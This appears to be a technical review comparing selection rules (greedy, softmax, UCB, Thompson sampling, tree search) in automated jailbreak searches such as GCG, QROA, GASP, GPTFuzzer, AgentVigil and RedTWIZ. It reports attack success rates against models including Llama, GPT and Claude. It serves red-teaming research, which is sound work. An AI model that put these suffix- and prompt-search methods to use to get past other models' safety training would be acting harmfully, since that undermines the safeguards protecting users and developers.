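Suppose the target has ten tokens. With suffix A, the model gives the first token a probability of 0.1 and each of the others 0.99, for a total loss of about 2.4. With suffix B, it gives the first token 0.6 and each of the others 0.75, for a total of about 3.1. GCG keeps A because its loss is lower. But if the model always writes its most likely token, A probably fails at the first token, while B produces the whole target opening because every token in it has a probability above one half.

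Liao and Sun found that giving the first few tokens more weight in the loss didn't remove the problem.

A suffix can also score well and still fail, when the first token is right but the rest of the answer is useless. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (2024) describes a random search for suffixes that make a model begin with "Sure". With long suffixes on Gemma 7B, the search often achieved this, but the judge still didn't count the answer as harmful. Kumar, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *AmpleGCG-Plus*, conclude that a low loss is neither sufficient nor necessary for success. The loss is still informative, since Liao and Sun found that suffixes with lower losses were more likely to work.

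### The successful suffixes that GCG discards

If the loss is an unreliable guide, some of the candidates that GCG rejects should work. Liao and Sun tested this by running GCG as usual, storing every candidate, and then trying them all on the model. An answer counted as a success only if it passed a keyword test and a separate model rated it harmful.

On Llama 2 7B Chat, the suffix with the lowest loss worked for 20% of 30 AdvBench requests, while at least one stored candidate worked for 77%. When any candidate worked for a request, about 12,300 did on average. On Vicuna-7B, the corresponding rates were 93% and 100%, with about 46,200 working suffixes per request.

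The 20% figure is for one attempt per request, while the 77% figure is for a very large number, about 192,000 in a later experiment with the same set-up. More attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. A judge that wrongly passes one failed answer in 10,000 would pass about 19 of 192,000. Errors that rare can't account for thousands of successes, but candidates from one step differ in only one token, so a judge may make the same mistake on a whole group of them. Kumar and colleagues found that the judge in this work was too lenient. They re-examined the suffix generator that Liao and Sun later built, and its success rate with 100 attempts fell from 93% to 81% when a second judge had to agree.

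In this experiment, GCG still continued from the lowest-loss candidate at every step. Liao and Sun only changed which suffixes they tested at the end. Their result is good evidence that researchers should test more than the final suffix, but it doesn't show that the search would have done better by continuing from a rejected candidate.

A later comparison suggests that where a search looks does matter. Liao and Sun took 56 requests on which every stored candidate had failed and tried 257 suffixes from a search for universal suffixes. For 80% of the requests, at least one of these worked. Working suffixes therefore existed, but the single-request searches had tried huge numbers of similar strings in regions that contained none. The universal suffixes were more varied, with an average of 51 edits between any two, compared with 28 for the stored candidates. Variety may not fully explain the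 result, because searching for suffixes that work on many requests also favors robust ones.

Liao and Sun then trained a language model, AmpleGCG, on the successful suffixes so that it could generate new ones for any request within seconds. They compared three ways of drawing 200 suffixes from it. Beam search looks for the suffixes to which AmpleGCG assigns the highest probability. Group beam search does the same but penalises suffixes for resembling each other. Top-p sampling builds each suffix at random from the more probable tokens.

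| Method | Requests solved | Working suffixes per solved request |
|---|---|---|
| Group beam search | 99% | 11 |
| Beam search | 94% | 32 |
| Top-p sampling | 91% | 15 |

Beam search found almost three times as many working suffixes per request as group beam search, but solved fewer requests. It concentrated on the suffixes to which AmpleGCG gave the highest probability, and many of these worked for most requests but none worked for a few hard ones. Random sampling solved the fewest requests, 94%, because it kept producing the same strings. Its 1,000 draws gave only 208 different suffixes. Group beam search, which penalises similarity, explored more efficiently than random sampling.

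### Scoring candidates by what they may lead to

Xiao (2026), in *TACS*, a single-author preprint from August 2026, keeps a greedy rule and changes the score. The search proposes candidates as GCG does, then rates each candidate *a* by

$$E(a) = L_{\text{now}}(a) + \beta\, L_{\text{first}}(a) - \gamma\, \Delta(a)$$

*L*_now is the usual target loss, averaged over the training requests. *L*_first is the loss on only the beginning of the target, which penalises suffixes that leave the model likely to refuse at the first word. The look-ahead term Δ estimates how much the next step could improve the candidate. The constants β and γ set the weights, and a lower score is better.

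In an invented example, β is 0.5 and γ is 1. Candidate A has a current loss of 2.0, a first-token loss of 1.5 and a look-ahead of 0.1, so it scores 2.65. Candidate B has a current loss of 2.2, a first-token loss of 0.6 and a look-ahead of 0.5, so it scores 2.0. GCG would keep A because its current loss is lower, while TACS would keep B because its score is lower.

TACS estimates the look-ahead from gradient information about the edited positions and the new tokens, because running the next step for every candidate would take a lot of computation. Li and colleagues found that gradients rank individual swaps very poorly, so this estimate is probably rough.

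TACS therefore applies a correction that limits how much the search relies on the look-ahead score. It uses a softmax to turn the look-ahead scores into a probability for each candidate, and does the same with reference scores that leave out the look-ahead. A small classifier learns to distinguish candidates drawn from the two distributions. TACS penalizes candidates that look typical of the look-ahead distribution but not of the reference distribution. The search then takes the candidate with the lowest corrected score as the incumbent, so the choice is not random even though the calculation uses softmax.

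Xiao optimised universal suffixes on 20 HarmBench behaviours and tested them on 200. Every method ran for 500 steps with batches of 128. The comparison includes GJO, an earlier method that loosens the objective so that suffixes transfer better.

| Method | ASR, Llama 3 8B | ASR, Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 20.5% | 30.8% |
| GJO | 61.5% | 64.0% |
| TACS without the look-ahead | 80.5% | 67.5% |
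| TACS without the correction | 89.5% | 74.5% |
| TACS | 96.0% | 77.8% |

The suffixes found on Llama 3 also transferred better. Their average ASR on seven other models was 50.3%, compared with 40.4% for GJO and 10.6% for GCG. Without the look-ahead, the average was 42.7%.

Xiao argues that greedy selection is short-sighted, and the loss curves fit this explanation. After about step 350, the losses of GCG and GJO kept falling, but their success rates hardly moved. TACS often had a higher loss than the other methods but a better success rate.

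However, the look-ahead can't explain most of TACS's lead over GCG. On Llama 3, TACS beats GCG by 75.5 points, and it still leads by 60 without the look-ahead. That version keeps the first-token loss and the correction, but the correction can change little because the two scores it compares now differ at most in their weights. The first-token loss would then account for a very large gain, although Liao and Sun got little from a similar change and the targets in Xiao's runs were only two tokens long. Xiao reports no run without the first-token loss, so the source of most of the improvement is unclear.

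The look-ahead's own contribution, 15.5 points on Llama 3 and 10.3 on Llama 2, is better supported because it comes from removing only that part. But Xiao doesn't report how much results vary between runs. The budget is also measured in steps, which doesn't count any extra computation the new score requires. Until someone else repeats the experiment, the only evidence for these figures is one preprint.

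### Random choice or a better score?

Softmax selection and TACS both keep suffixes that greedy selection would reject, but softmax selection chooses at random, with probabilities based on the loss, while TACS adds a term to the score. If two candidates each have a loss of 2.7, softmax selection gives them the same chance, even if one is a single swap away from success and the other will never lead to it. An extra term could distinguish them, but only if it measures something relevant. Random choice has the advantage of needing no theory of how the loss goes wrong.

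So far the better scores have the stronger results. Apart from TACS, the clearest case is a change that Xu and colleagues made to the loss. Their version also penalises a suffix if the model would follow the target opening with a refusal, as in "Sure, here is how to brew tea. However, I can't help with that." For a refusal *r*, the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_1(s) = -\log p(t \mid x, s) + \alpha \log p(r \mid x, s, t)$$

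where *t* is the target opening and α, unrelated to the constant in T-GCG, sets the strength of the penalty. The success rate rose from 65% to 100%, and the average number of steps fell from 620 to 261. Xu and colleagues also dropped an unhelpful target template in the same comparison, one that made the model admit that its answer was harmful, so the new loss may not deserve all the credit. Softmax sampling had made no difference to the success rate in the same series of tests.

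The evidence on the two sides is uneven, though. The evidence against random selection comes from one small model at nearly greedy temperatures, plus a control that randomised only the proposals. The evidence for better scores comes from the papers that introduced them, and published GCG baselines disagree so much that only comparisons within a paper are safe. None of these papers samples the incumbent using an improved score, which would show whether randomness still helps once the score is better. TACS already computes the probabilities needed for this test at every step after its warm-up, but it then takes the minimum instead of sampling.

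## How does an upper-confidence-bound rule decide which suffix to try?

Greedy and softmax selection use only each candidate's score. That is enough for an exact loss, but not for the noisy scores of a black-box search. A suffix that scored 0.6 on its only query may have been lucky, while an average of 0.6 over 50 queries is more reliable. An upper confidence bound (UCB) accounts for this by adding a bonus to each suffix's average, and the bonus shrinks as that suffix is tried more often.

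### Where the bonus comes from

Suppose a judge scores each answer between 0 and 1, and a search has tried one suffix *n* times. The average of those scores, μ̂, estimates the suffix's true average, μ. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits how often the estimate is too low by *b* or more:

$$P(\mu \ge \hat\mu + b) \le e^{-2nb^2}$$

To turn this into a bonus, choose an acceptable error probability δ, set the right-hand side equal to it and solve for *b*. The result is *b* = √(ln(1/δ) / 2*n*). A long search makes many estimates, so δ should shrink as the total number of trials *N* grows. Setting δ to 1/*N*⁴ gives a bonus of √(2 ln *N* / *n*), the textbook form that Lin uses. A constant *c* makes the strength of the bonus adjustable:

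$$\mathrm{UCB}(s) = \hat\mu(s) + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n(s)}}$$

The rule tries the suffix with the highest value. The textbook form uses a *c* of about 1.4. Quadrupling the number of times a suffix has been tried halves its bonus. While the search ignores a suffix, its bonus grows slowly with ln *N*, so the suffix eventually gets another trial.

Lin compares UCB with a cruder rule, ε-greedy, which picks an option at random with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the best one so far. Its random picks fall as often on options that many trials have shown to be poor as on options it has barely tested, whereas UCB directs exploration to the barely tested ones.

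### Three suffixes after 30 trials

Suppose a search against the toy model that refuses questions about tea has run 30 trials on three suffixes (the numbers are invented).

| Suffix | Trials | Average score | UCB, *c* = 0.1 | UCB, *c* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 0.30 | **0.34** | 0.42 |
| B | 8 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| C | 2 | 0.10 | 0.23 | **0.49** |

Greedy selection picks A because A has the highest average. UCB also picks A when *c* is 0.1, but it picks C when *c* is 0.3, because C has been tried only twice and its average is still uncertain.

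With *c* = 0.3, if C scores 0.9 on its third trial, its average rises to 0.37 and the rule tries it again. If C scores 0.1, its UCB falls to 0.42 and the rule tries B next. With *c* = 0.1 and no change in the averages, the rule would not try C a third time until about trial 4,300.

The choice of *c* therefore matters a great deal, and Hoeffding's inequality is little help in making it. The textbook value gives suffix C a UCB of 1.94 on a scale that ends at 1, so researchers often use smaller values. But with *c* = 0.1 and 30 trials, the inequality guarantees only that the true average exceeds the bound at most 93% of the time. The bonus is then a way to tune the search and no longer a useful confidence bound.

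### What the theory guarantees

With the textbook bonus, regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of trials, *N*. To sketch the argument, suppose an arm's true average is lower than the best arm's by a gap Δ. As long as the averages stay within their bounds, the rule picks this arm only while twice its bonus is at least Δ, since luck may have raised its average by one bonus and the rule adds another. That stops after about 8 ln *N* / Δ² trials of the arm. Each adds Δ to the regret, for a total of about 8 ln *N* / Δ, which only doubles when *N* goes from a thousand to a million. Greedy selection can settle on the wrong arm after a few unlucky trials and then add Δ to the regret on every later trial.

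*On Speeding Up Language Model Evaluation* (2024) uses a relative of UCB to choose between prompts and relies on the same 1/Δ² relationship. The method needs only a few evaluations to rule out a clearly bad prompt, but many to rule out one that is nearly as good as the best.

The guarantee holds only with a manageable number of arms, fixed average rewards and a player who wants the highest total reward. *In-Domain African Languages Translation Using LLMs and Multi-armed Bandits* (2025) describes a case close to these conditions, in which a bandit rule chooses one of several translation systems for each sentence and every good translation counts towards the total. Choosing between known attack methods is another close case. In *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane*, Shukla, Ritik and colleagues (2026) run bandit rules over 70 methods, few enough that each can be tried several times before the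 rule starts to favour any.

UCB has to try each arm at least once, and a suffix search has far too many arms for that. Even a dozen inferior arms could use up the whole budget in the worst case, because with 25,000 queries and a gap of 0.2, the formula allows about 2,000 trials for each. In practice, UCB usually drops such arms sooner.

The assumption that rewards are fixed is less of a problem. If nobody updates the target model during the search, a suffix's average reward stays the same throughout. Its value as a starting point for edits falls as the search uses up the easy improvements, but UCB measures only how well the suffix itself works.

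Nor is the highest total reward the aim of a suffix search.

### When only the final pick counts

Best-arm identification is the task of finding the best arm, regardless of what the trials earn. *On Sequential Elimination Algorithms for Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2016) distinguishes two versions. A player can fix the required confidence and try to reach it in as few trials as possible, or fix the number of trials and try to maximize the chance of picking the best arm. A suffix search with a query budget is closer to the second version.

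A rule can be good at earning reward and poor at this task. The relevant measure is simple regret, the gap between the true average of the best arm and that of the arm the player names at the end. *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits* (2008) proves that the smaller a rule's total regret, the larger its simple regret must be, in the sense of a lower bound. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi state the bound as

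$$r_n \ge e^{-C R_n}$$

where *r*ₙ is the simple regret after *n* trials, *R*ₙ is the total regret and *C* is a constant. The reason is that a rule with low total regret seldom tries the arms that look inferior, so it has little evidence against them and may have misjudged one.

If *R*ₙ grows with ln *n*, as it does for UCB, the right-hand side shrinks only like a power of *n*. A rule designed for the final pick can do much better. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi describe one called successive rejects, which tests all surviving arms equally often, drops the worst, and repeats this until one is left. With *K* arms its simple regret is of order

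$$\exp\left(-\frac{c'\,n}{H \ln K}\right), \qquad H = \sum_{i \ne i^*} \frac{1}{\Delta_i^2}$$

where *c*′ is a constant, *i*\* is the best arm and *H* measures how hard the arms are to tell apart. Under this formula, doubling the budget squares the error. When the error falls like 1/*n*, doubling the budget only halves it.

If the averages in the example were the true ones, B would contribute 400 to *H* and C would contribute 25. Almost all the difficulty comes from telling A and B apart, although a searcher who needs one working suffix could use either.

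Shukla and colleagues test both aims. In one setting, the attacker learns which methods work on a set of practice requests, then applies the result to new requests without learning further. This resembles best-arm identification. In the other setting, the attacker keeps learning on the new requests, where every success counts, so ordinary regret is the right measure.

### How QROA applies the rule to suffixes

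Jawad and colleagues call their black-box method QROA, for Query-Response Optimization Attack, and describe it as an adaptation of UCB to a very large set of arms. It repeats the following round until the queries run out:

1. UCB picks one suffix, the parent, from which the round will start.
2. The program makes 10,000 variants of the parent. Each token has a 50% chance of giving way to a random token from the vocabulary.
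3. A small neural network predicts the score of every variant, and the program keeps the 100 with the highest predictions.
4. The program queries the target model once with each of the 100 and once more with the parent. A classifier grades the answers, and the program updates the average score and trial count of each suffix.
5. The suffixes go into a replay memory that holds the latest 6,400 entries. The program draws 1,024 of these at random and trains the network to predict their average scores.

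A budget of 25,000 queries is enough for about 250 rounds. In those rounds, the network screens about 2.5 million variants, and the target model receives 1% of them.

The network is a surrogate model, a stand-in that takes much less compute to run than the target. It makes a bandit approach workable with so many arms. In plain UCB, trying one arm gives no information about the others. The surrogate has about 70,000 trainable weights on top of GPT-2's token embeddings, which stay fixed. Tokens with related uses tend to have similar embeddings, so a high score for one suffix also raises the predictions for suffixes built from related tokens. The replay memory keeps the network from fitting only the latest round, in which nearly all the suffixes are variants of the same parent.

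A variant of a ten-token suffix has five new tokens on average, and only about 1 in 100 variants differs from its parent in exactly one token, although Jawad and colleagues describe these edits as a search of the parent's local neighbourhood. GCG changes at most one token per step. Much of QROA's exploration happens when it generates variants, before any selection rule applies.

When a parent's average reaches 0.2, the program adds it to a list of finalists. After the search, the program queries the model 30 times with each finalist and applies a z-test, which checks whether the suffix's true average is likely to be above 0.2. Suppose a finalist averages 0.30 over the 30 queries, with a standard deviation of 0.4. Its *z* value is 0.10 divided by 0.4/√30, or about 1.37. A suffix whose true average was 0.2 would do at least this well about 9% of the time. The limit is 10%, so the finalist just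 passes, while one that averaged 0.25 with the same standard deviation would fail.

This last stage is a small best-arm identification problem. It tests suffixes repeatedly, while the main loop queries most suffixes only once.

### The bonus in QROA is almost zero

The pseudocode in the paper's appendix gives the exact rule for choosing the parent:

$$x^\star = \arg\max_x \left( \hat S(x) + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{n(x)+1}} \right)$$

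Here *Ŝ*(*x*) is the average score of suffix *x*, *n*(*x*) is the number of times the program has queried it, and *N* is the number of queries so far. The extra 1 keeps the bonus finite for a suffix the program has not yet queried. The main difference from the textbook formula is the constant, which Jawad and colleagues set to 0.01.

After 25,000 queries, a suffix with no trials has a bonus of 0.032, one with a single trial 0.023 and one with ten trials 0.010. A suffix tried once can therefore overtake one tried ten times only if their average scores, which run from 0 to 1, are within about 0.013 of each other. With this constant, the rule would always pick A in the example with A, B and C. In effect, QROA chooses the parent with the highest average score and uses the bonus only to settle near-ties.

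The program queries the parent again in every round, so a suffix that scored well at first by luck soon loses its place. If a suffix scores 0.9 once and then 0.1 three times, its average falls to 0.3, while its best single score stays at 0.9. This correction comes from the averaging and would work just as well without the bonus.

The surrogate has no bonus for uncertainty either. It ranks the 10,000 variants by predicted score alone, so an unfamiliar variant gets a query only if its predicted score is high.

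### What QROA found, and what it leaves open

Jawad and colleagues' success measure, ASR@20%, counts a suffix only if it works in at least 20% of trials. The table shows how ASR@20% grew with the number of queries per request for 50 requests from AdvBench.

| Model | 5,000 queries | 10,000 | 20,000 | 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 50% | 62% | 76% | 84% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42% | 62% | 74% | 74% |
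| Llama 2 7B Chat | 16% | 18% | 20% | 24% |
| Falcon-7B | 70% | 84% | 90% | 92% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66% | 80% | 90% | 92% |
| GPT-4o mini | 24% | 32% | 42% | 44% |

Six times the budget adds 34 percentage points on Vicuna but only 8 on Llama 2, which is four requests out of 50. Results on Qwen do not improve after 20,000 queries. The remaining requests may have no working suffix of this length, or the search may have settled in regions without one.

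A second experiment suggests that some failures come from the search. Jawad and colleagues also looked for universal suffixes, scoring each by its average over 20 requests. Each evaluation therefore takes 20 queries, so a limit of 20,000 queries allows only about 1,000 evaluations. On requests not used in the search, the resulting suffix reached an ASR@20% of 90% on Vicuna, 25% on Llama 2, 92% on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 44% on GPT-4o mini. One suffix did about as well as separate searches that used 30,000 queries per request. The two sets of requests may differ in difficulty, but Liao and Sun also found that universal suffixes worked on requests for which single-request searches had failed.

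QROA also does better when it starts with suffixes that have worked on other requests. On an older version of GPT-3.5 with a sampling temperature of zero, this raised its success rate from 42% to 56% of requests and cut the average number of queries from 1,518 to 431. On Llama 2, the ASR@20% at 25,000 queries rose from 24% to 82% when the search started with suffixes from GCG, but the team also changed the suffix length and the surrogate's embeddings.

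None of these experiments tests the UCB term on its own. Jawad and colleagues vary the budget, the starting suffixes and the classifier that scores the answers, but report no run with *c* set to zero or to a larger value such as 0.3. The arithmetic above suggests removing the bonus would change little. Such a test would also need repeated runs, because Vicuna at 25,000 queries scores 78% in the main results and 84% in the comparison of classifiers. QROA's success rates are therefore evidence for random edits, a surrogate and repeated testing of the parent, but little evidence for UCB.

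### GASP puts the uncertainty into the surrogate

In *GASP*, Basani and Zhang (2024) use a surrogate that estimates its own uncertainty. They first train a language model to write readable suffixes, and it generates 20 to 25 for each request. The search then has to find a good one with only about six queries to the target model.

The program uses Bayesian optimisation, a family of methods for finding the best point of a function that is impractical to evaluate many times. It represents each proposed suffix as a list of numbers taken from the generator's last layer, tests two suffixes chosen at random, and fits a Gaussian process to their scores. The Gaussian process predicts a score for every untested suffix, with a standard deviation that is small near tested suffixes and large far from them.

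A second rule, the acquisition function, uses both numbers to choose the next suffix. One option is a confidence bound. Low scores mark success in GASP, so the bound subtracts the uncertainty where UCB would add it:

$$\alpha(z) = \mu(z) - \beta\,\sigma(z)$$

Here *z* is a suffix, μ(*z*) is its predicted score, σ(*z*) is the standard deviation of that prediction, and β sets the strength of exploration. Basani and Zhang list β as 0.25. Suppose one suffix has a predicted score of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and another has a predicted score of 1.3 and a standard deviation of 0.8. Their bounds are 1.175 and 1.1. The program tries the second suffix because its bound is lower, even though its predicted score is worse.

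Basani and Zhang compared the upper-confidence-bound rule with two alternatives. Probability of improvement picks the suffix most likely to beat the best score so far, even if only slightly. Expected improvement also takes into account how large the gain would be. On two Llama 3 models, expected improvement reached the highest success rate within a few iterations. The upper-confidence-bound rule came close but took longer, and probability of improvement stopped making progress early. They report the same pattern on Mistral 7B and Falcon-7B.

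That result makes sense because the search needs only one good suffix, and expected improvement scores a candidate only by how much it might beat the best one found so far. The comparison is the closest thing in this literature to a test of the confidence bound itself, but it has no greedy control that ignores uncertainty, and a different value of β might have changed the ranking.

The search also succeeded most often when it started with two random suffixes. With the same total budget, starting with three or four lowered the success rate because each extra random suffix left fewer tests for the surrogate to guide.

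GASP's measured success rate depends heavily on the judge. On Llama 3 8B, with ten attempts per request, it is 71% by GASP's own judge, 34% by an independent judge, StrongREJECT, and 1% by a keyword test. GASP's own judge also guided the search, so the 71% partly reflects suffixes tuned to that judge. Basani and Zhang attribute the 1% to harmful answers that included warnings, which the keyword test wrongly counted as refusals.

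GASP needs far fewer queries than QROA. Its test on GPT-4o used 1,723 requests in total. But its bandit problem is much easier, because the generator has already narrowed the choice to about two dozen suffixes.

### UCB against other rules in ordinary prompt optimisation

*Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search* (Pryzant, Iter and colleagues, 2023) directly compares bandit rules outside adversarial search, in a method for improving text-classification prompts. In each round, a language model criticises the current prompts and writes new versions, and a selection rule decides which four continue. Each candidate prompt is an arm, and each trial tests one prompt on randomly chosen examples.

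They compared five rules with equal budgets. The first spreads the trials evenly. UCB-E replaces the ln *N* in UCB with a constant to explore more. Successive halving resembles successive rejects but drops the worse half of the candidates after each phase. The two tasks were recognising attempts to jailbreak a model and recognising false statements. Scores are F1, which combines the share of true cases a classifier finds with the share of its alarms that are correct, and 1 is perfect.

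| Rule | Jailbreak detection, 25 trials per prompt | Jailbreak detection, 50 trials | Lie detection, 25 trials | Lie detection, 50 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even spread | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| UCB | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| UCB-E | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Successive rejects | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Successive halving | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.62 |

Only the prompts that survive matter here, so this is best-arm identification. Pryzant and colleagues expected successive rejects to win, but UCB beat it in three of the four columns of results and tied in the fourth. The researchers suggest UCB may balance exploration and exploitation better in practice, while successive rejects stops testing weak-looking candidates too early.

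The differences between the bandit rules are small, though. Each figure is an average of three runs on 150 test examples. In a separate test with 12 runs and fewer trials per prompt, the standard error was about 0.006, which would be about 0.012 for three runs, so a lead of 0.02 could easily be noise. The results for jailbreak detection are more convincing, because every bandit rule beat an even spread by at least 0.03, and mostly by more.

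Pryzant and colleagues set *c* to 2.0, which is 200 times QROA's value, and tested no other setting. After 20 rounds, a prompt with 25 trials would have a bonus of about 0.69. A prompt whose average was 0.1 higher would have the same score, average plus bonus, at about 34 trials. By the formula, UCB at this setting should spread its trials fairly evenly, so it is hard to explain why it clearly beat an even spread.

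The comparison supports adaptive testing when there are few candidates and their scores are noisy. This is the case when a suffix search has a shortlist of finalists, or uses a generator like GASP's that proposes two dozen suffixes.

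## How do search methods choose what to extend in a growing pool of prompts?

Some black-box methods keep a pool of whole prompts and extend it by rewriting prompts already in it. Others choose which of several attack strategies to try next. Both kinds have to decide what to build on, as a suffix search does, though neither edits suffix tokens. Their developers have also compared several selection rules on the same target with the same budget, which is rare in work on suffix searches.

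### Seed scheduling comes from software testing

Fuzzing finds bugs by feeding a program many random or partly random inputs. The fuzzer keeps a pool of inputs, called seeds. In each round it picks a seed, changes it and runs the program on the result. If the program crashes or takes a path through its code that no earlier input triggered, the new input joins the pool. Seed scheduling is the choice of which seed to change next. Some fuzzers cycle through the pool, and others use bandit rules or tree search.

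*GPTFUZZER* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) applied this loop to language models. Its seeds are 77 templates that people had written to get around a model's refusals, each with a slot for the request. ChatGPT expands, shortens or rephrases a template, imitates its style, or merges it with another. The program then tries the new template on 100 requests, and the template's reward is the share of answers that a judge counts as successes. A template joins the pool if it succeeds at least once. At 100 queries per template, a budget of 50,000 queries covers 500 new templates.

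GPTFuzzer gives the reward to the template that ChatGPT rewrote, so a template's score measures how good its rewrites are. In QROA, UCB instead uses the suffix's own success rate. GPTFuzzer's score is a better guide to which candidate to extend, because a weak candidate can be a good starting point.

Templates can enter the pool easily. In a validation test, the judge wrongly passed 2.7% of failed answers. If such errors were independent, a template that failed on all 100 requests would still enter the pool about 94% of the time. The real figure is probably lower, because a plain refusal is easy to recognise, but the pool can still fill up with weak templates.

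Yu and colleagues compared four selectors. The random selector gives every template the same chance. Round-robin takes them in order, which works poorly in a pool that grows quickly. If every rewrite joined the end of the queue, the first 77 rounds would add 77 new templates, the next 77 rounds would add 77 more, and the search would never get back to the originals. The other two selectors, UCB and MCTS-Explore (a form of tree search), use the rewards.

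### How UCB locks on to one family

Yu and colleagues warn that after an early success with one template, UCB may keep selecting that template and its descendants while better ones go untested. The exploration bonus is meant to prevent this, but it counts each template's trials separately, and a successful family keeps gaining untried templates.

Suppose template A and its descendants have had 30 of the first 35 rounds, with an average reward of 0.30. Template B has had the other five, with an average of 0.20. A new descendant of A, called A7, has just joined the pool. GPTFuzzer's UCB rule adds a bonus of *c*√(2 ln *N* / (*n* + 1)) to a template's average reward, where *N* counts all rounds and *n* counts the template's own. With *c* = 0.2, B scores 0.42, while A7 scores 0.53 from its bonus alone. UCB therefore selects A7, so the next round goes to the family that has already had most of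 them. If that round succeeds, the family gains another untried member.

MCTS-Explore adapts Monte Carlo tree search, which finds promising branches of a tree by sampling them. It arranges the pool as a tree, with the original templates at the top and each template's successful rewrites below it. The program starts with the original that has the highest UCB score, moves to that template's highest-scoring child, and continues down the tree in the same way. After the test, it updates the average and the trial count of every template on the path. A's count therefore includes all 30 rounds used on A and its descendants, which lowers A's score to 0.40, so B gets the next round.

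Ordinary tree search always continues to the bottom of the tree, so once a template has one successful rewrite, the search can no longer extend that template, even if it could produce more successful ones. MCTS-Explore therefore stops at each level with a fixed probability and rewrites the template it has reached. If that probability is 10%, a search heading for a template five levels down stops early about a third of the time.

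MCTS-Explore also reduces the reward for successes deep in the tree. If a new template earns a reward *r* above zero, every template on the path receives

$$r' = \max(r - \alpha\,\ell,\ \beta)$$

where *ℓ* is the length of the path, α is the penalty per level and β is a minimum. As an invented example, let α be 0.05 and β be 0.1. A reward of 0.5 becomes 0.40 on a path of length 2, 0.15 on a path of length 7 and 0.1 on a path of length 12. As a family gets deeper, its successes raise its average less, so other families can overtake it. The minimum ensures that a success never counts as a failure. The penalty could also hurt the search, because a deep family might really be the best one.

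### What the GPTFuzzer comparison found

Yu and colleagues ran each selector against Llama 2 7B Chat with the same 77 templates, 100 requests and 50,000 queries. They report the attack success rate (ASR) of the best single template and the share of requests on which at least one of the best five templates works. Before any search, the human-written templates scored 20% and 47%.

| Selector | Best template | Best five |
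|---|---|---|
| Random | 37% | 55% |
| Round-robin | 29% | 59% |
| UCB | 55% | 81% |
| MCTS-Explore | 60% | 87% |

The two selectors that use rewards did much better than the two that don't. UCB, which uses rewards, beat the better of the two that ignore rewards by 18 points with one template and 22 points with five.

MCTS-Explore's lead over UCB is much less certain, because it amounts to five or six requests out of 100 and Yu and colleagues report no repeated runs. Other results in the paper suggest that a gap of this size could easily change. When they changed only the human-written templates that MCTS-Explore started from, the best template's ASR ranged from 47% to 60%. A search that started only from templates that had failed on every request reached 53%, and its best five templates reached 93%, compared with 87% when the search started from the full set.

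The shapes of the search trees fit the explanation for lock-in. UCB's tree was extremely lopsided, the random and round-robin trees were balanced, and MCTS-Explore's fell in between. But the comparison doesn't include ordinary tree search or a version with only one of MCTS-Explore's two changes, so it can't show whether stopping early, reducing rewards deep in the tree, or the tree itself made the difference.

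How a search produces new candidates mattered about as much as the selector. When ChatGPT could use only one of the five kinds of rewriting, the best template's attack success rate (ASR) fell from 60% to between 23% and 47%. Merging two templates worked best of the five when each was used alone.

*AGENTVIGIL* (Wang, Siu and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler tree rule to search for prompt injections against AI agents. It computes a UCB score for every prompt in the tree, rather than walking down from the top, and rewrites the highest-scoring prompt or merges the top two. Testing a prompt also adds to the trial counts of its ancestors, which reduces their bonuses. A new descendant still seems to start with a large bonus of its own, so this rule may do less than MCTS-Explore to stop one family of prompts from dominating the search. Random selection made slower progress, but that test also removed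 the method's scoring system, so the difference can't be attributed to UCB alone.

### Four rules, seven attack types

A searcher can also apply these rules to a fixed list of attack types, each of which writes its own prompts. Horal, Pina and colleagues (2025) did this in *RedTWIZ*, for a competition in which teams tested AI coding assistants. Their list had seven types of multi-turn attack, few enough to try each one many times.

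The comparison included round-robin and three adaptive rules. Epsilon-greedy picked a random type 30% of the time. UCB used an exploration constant of 2. The third rule, Thompson sampling, keeps a probability distribution for each type's true success rate. Before any trials, every rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely, and the distribution narrows as results come in. At each turn, the program draws a random number from each distribution and tries the type with the highest draw.

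Suppose attack A has succeeded in 60 of 100 trials, and attack B in 2 of 4. A's draws will mostly fall between 0.5 and 0.7, but B's could fall almost anywhere, so B's draw is the higher one about 32% of the time. If B keeps succeeding half the time, its chance of being picked falls to about 13% after 44 trials. UCB also favours uncertain options, but it always makes the same choice from the same data.

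Horal and colleagues collected 200 results with round-robin, then gave each rule 200 trials.

| Target | Round-robin | Epsilon-greedy | UCB | Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.0% | 85.0% | 84.0% | 84.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 29.0% | 57.0% | 65.5% | 70.5% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 80.0% | 85.0% | 87.5% | 87.0% |

On Claude, some differences between the rules are too large to be due to chance. Every adaptive rule beats round-robin by at least 28 points, more than five times the standard error of the difference. Thompson sampling beats epsilon-greedy by 13.5 points, or 2.8 standard errors. UCB scores between those two, and 200 trials are too few to distinguish it from either.

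On Llama, no gap reaches two standard errors. On Nova Pro, only UCB's lead over round-robin does, and only barely, which is weak evidence when the table allows 18 comparisons. These calculations also understate the uncertainty because they treat the trials as independent, while in an adaptive search early luck affects which attacks come next.

The adaptive rules had little room to improve results on Llama, because six of the seven attack types succeeded at least 79% of the time in the round-robin run.

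The rules also spread their trials differently. On Llama, epsilon-greedy used one attack type for 147 of its 200 trials. Thompson sampling used the same type 121 times and never tried two of the others. UCB used no type more than 57 times. Horal and colleagues chose UCB for the competition partly because this spread suited their aim of testing a wide range of weaknesses.

In the best tournament, UCB reached success rates between 15.5% and 66% on five hardened models, but the tournament didn't test any other rule for comparison. UCB didn't always favor the more successful attack. Against one model, it gave 111 trials to an attack that worked 25% of the time and only 69 to one that worked 43.5% of the time.

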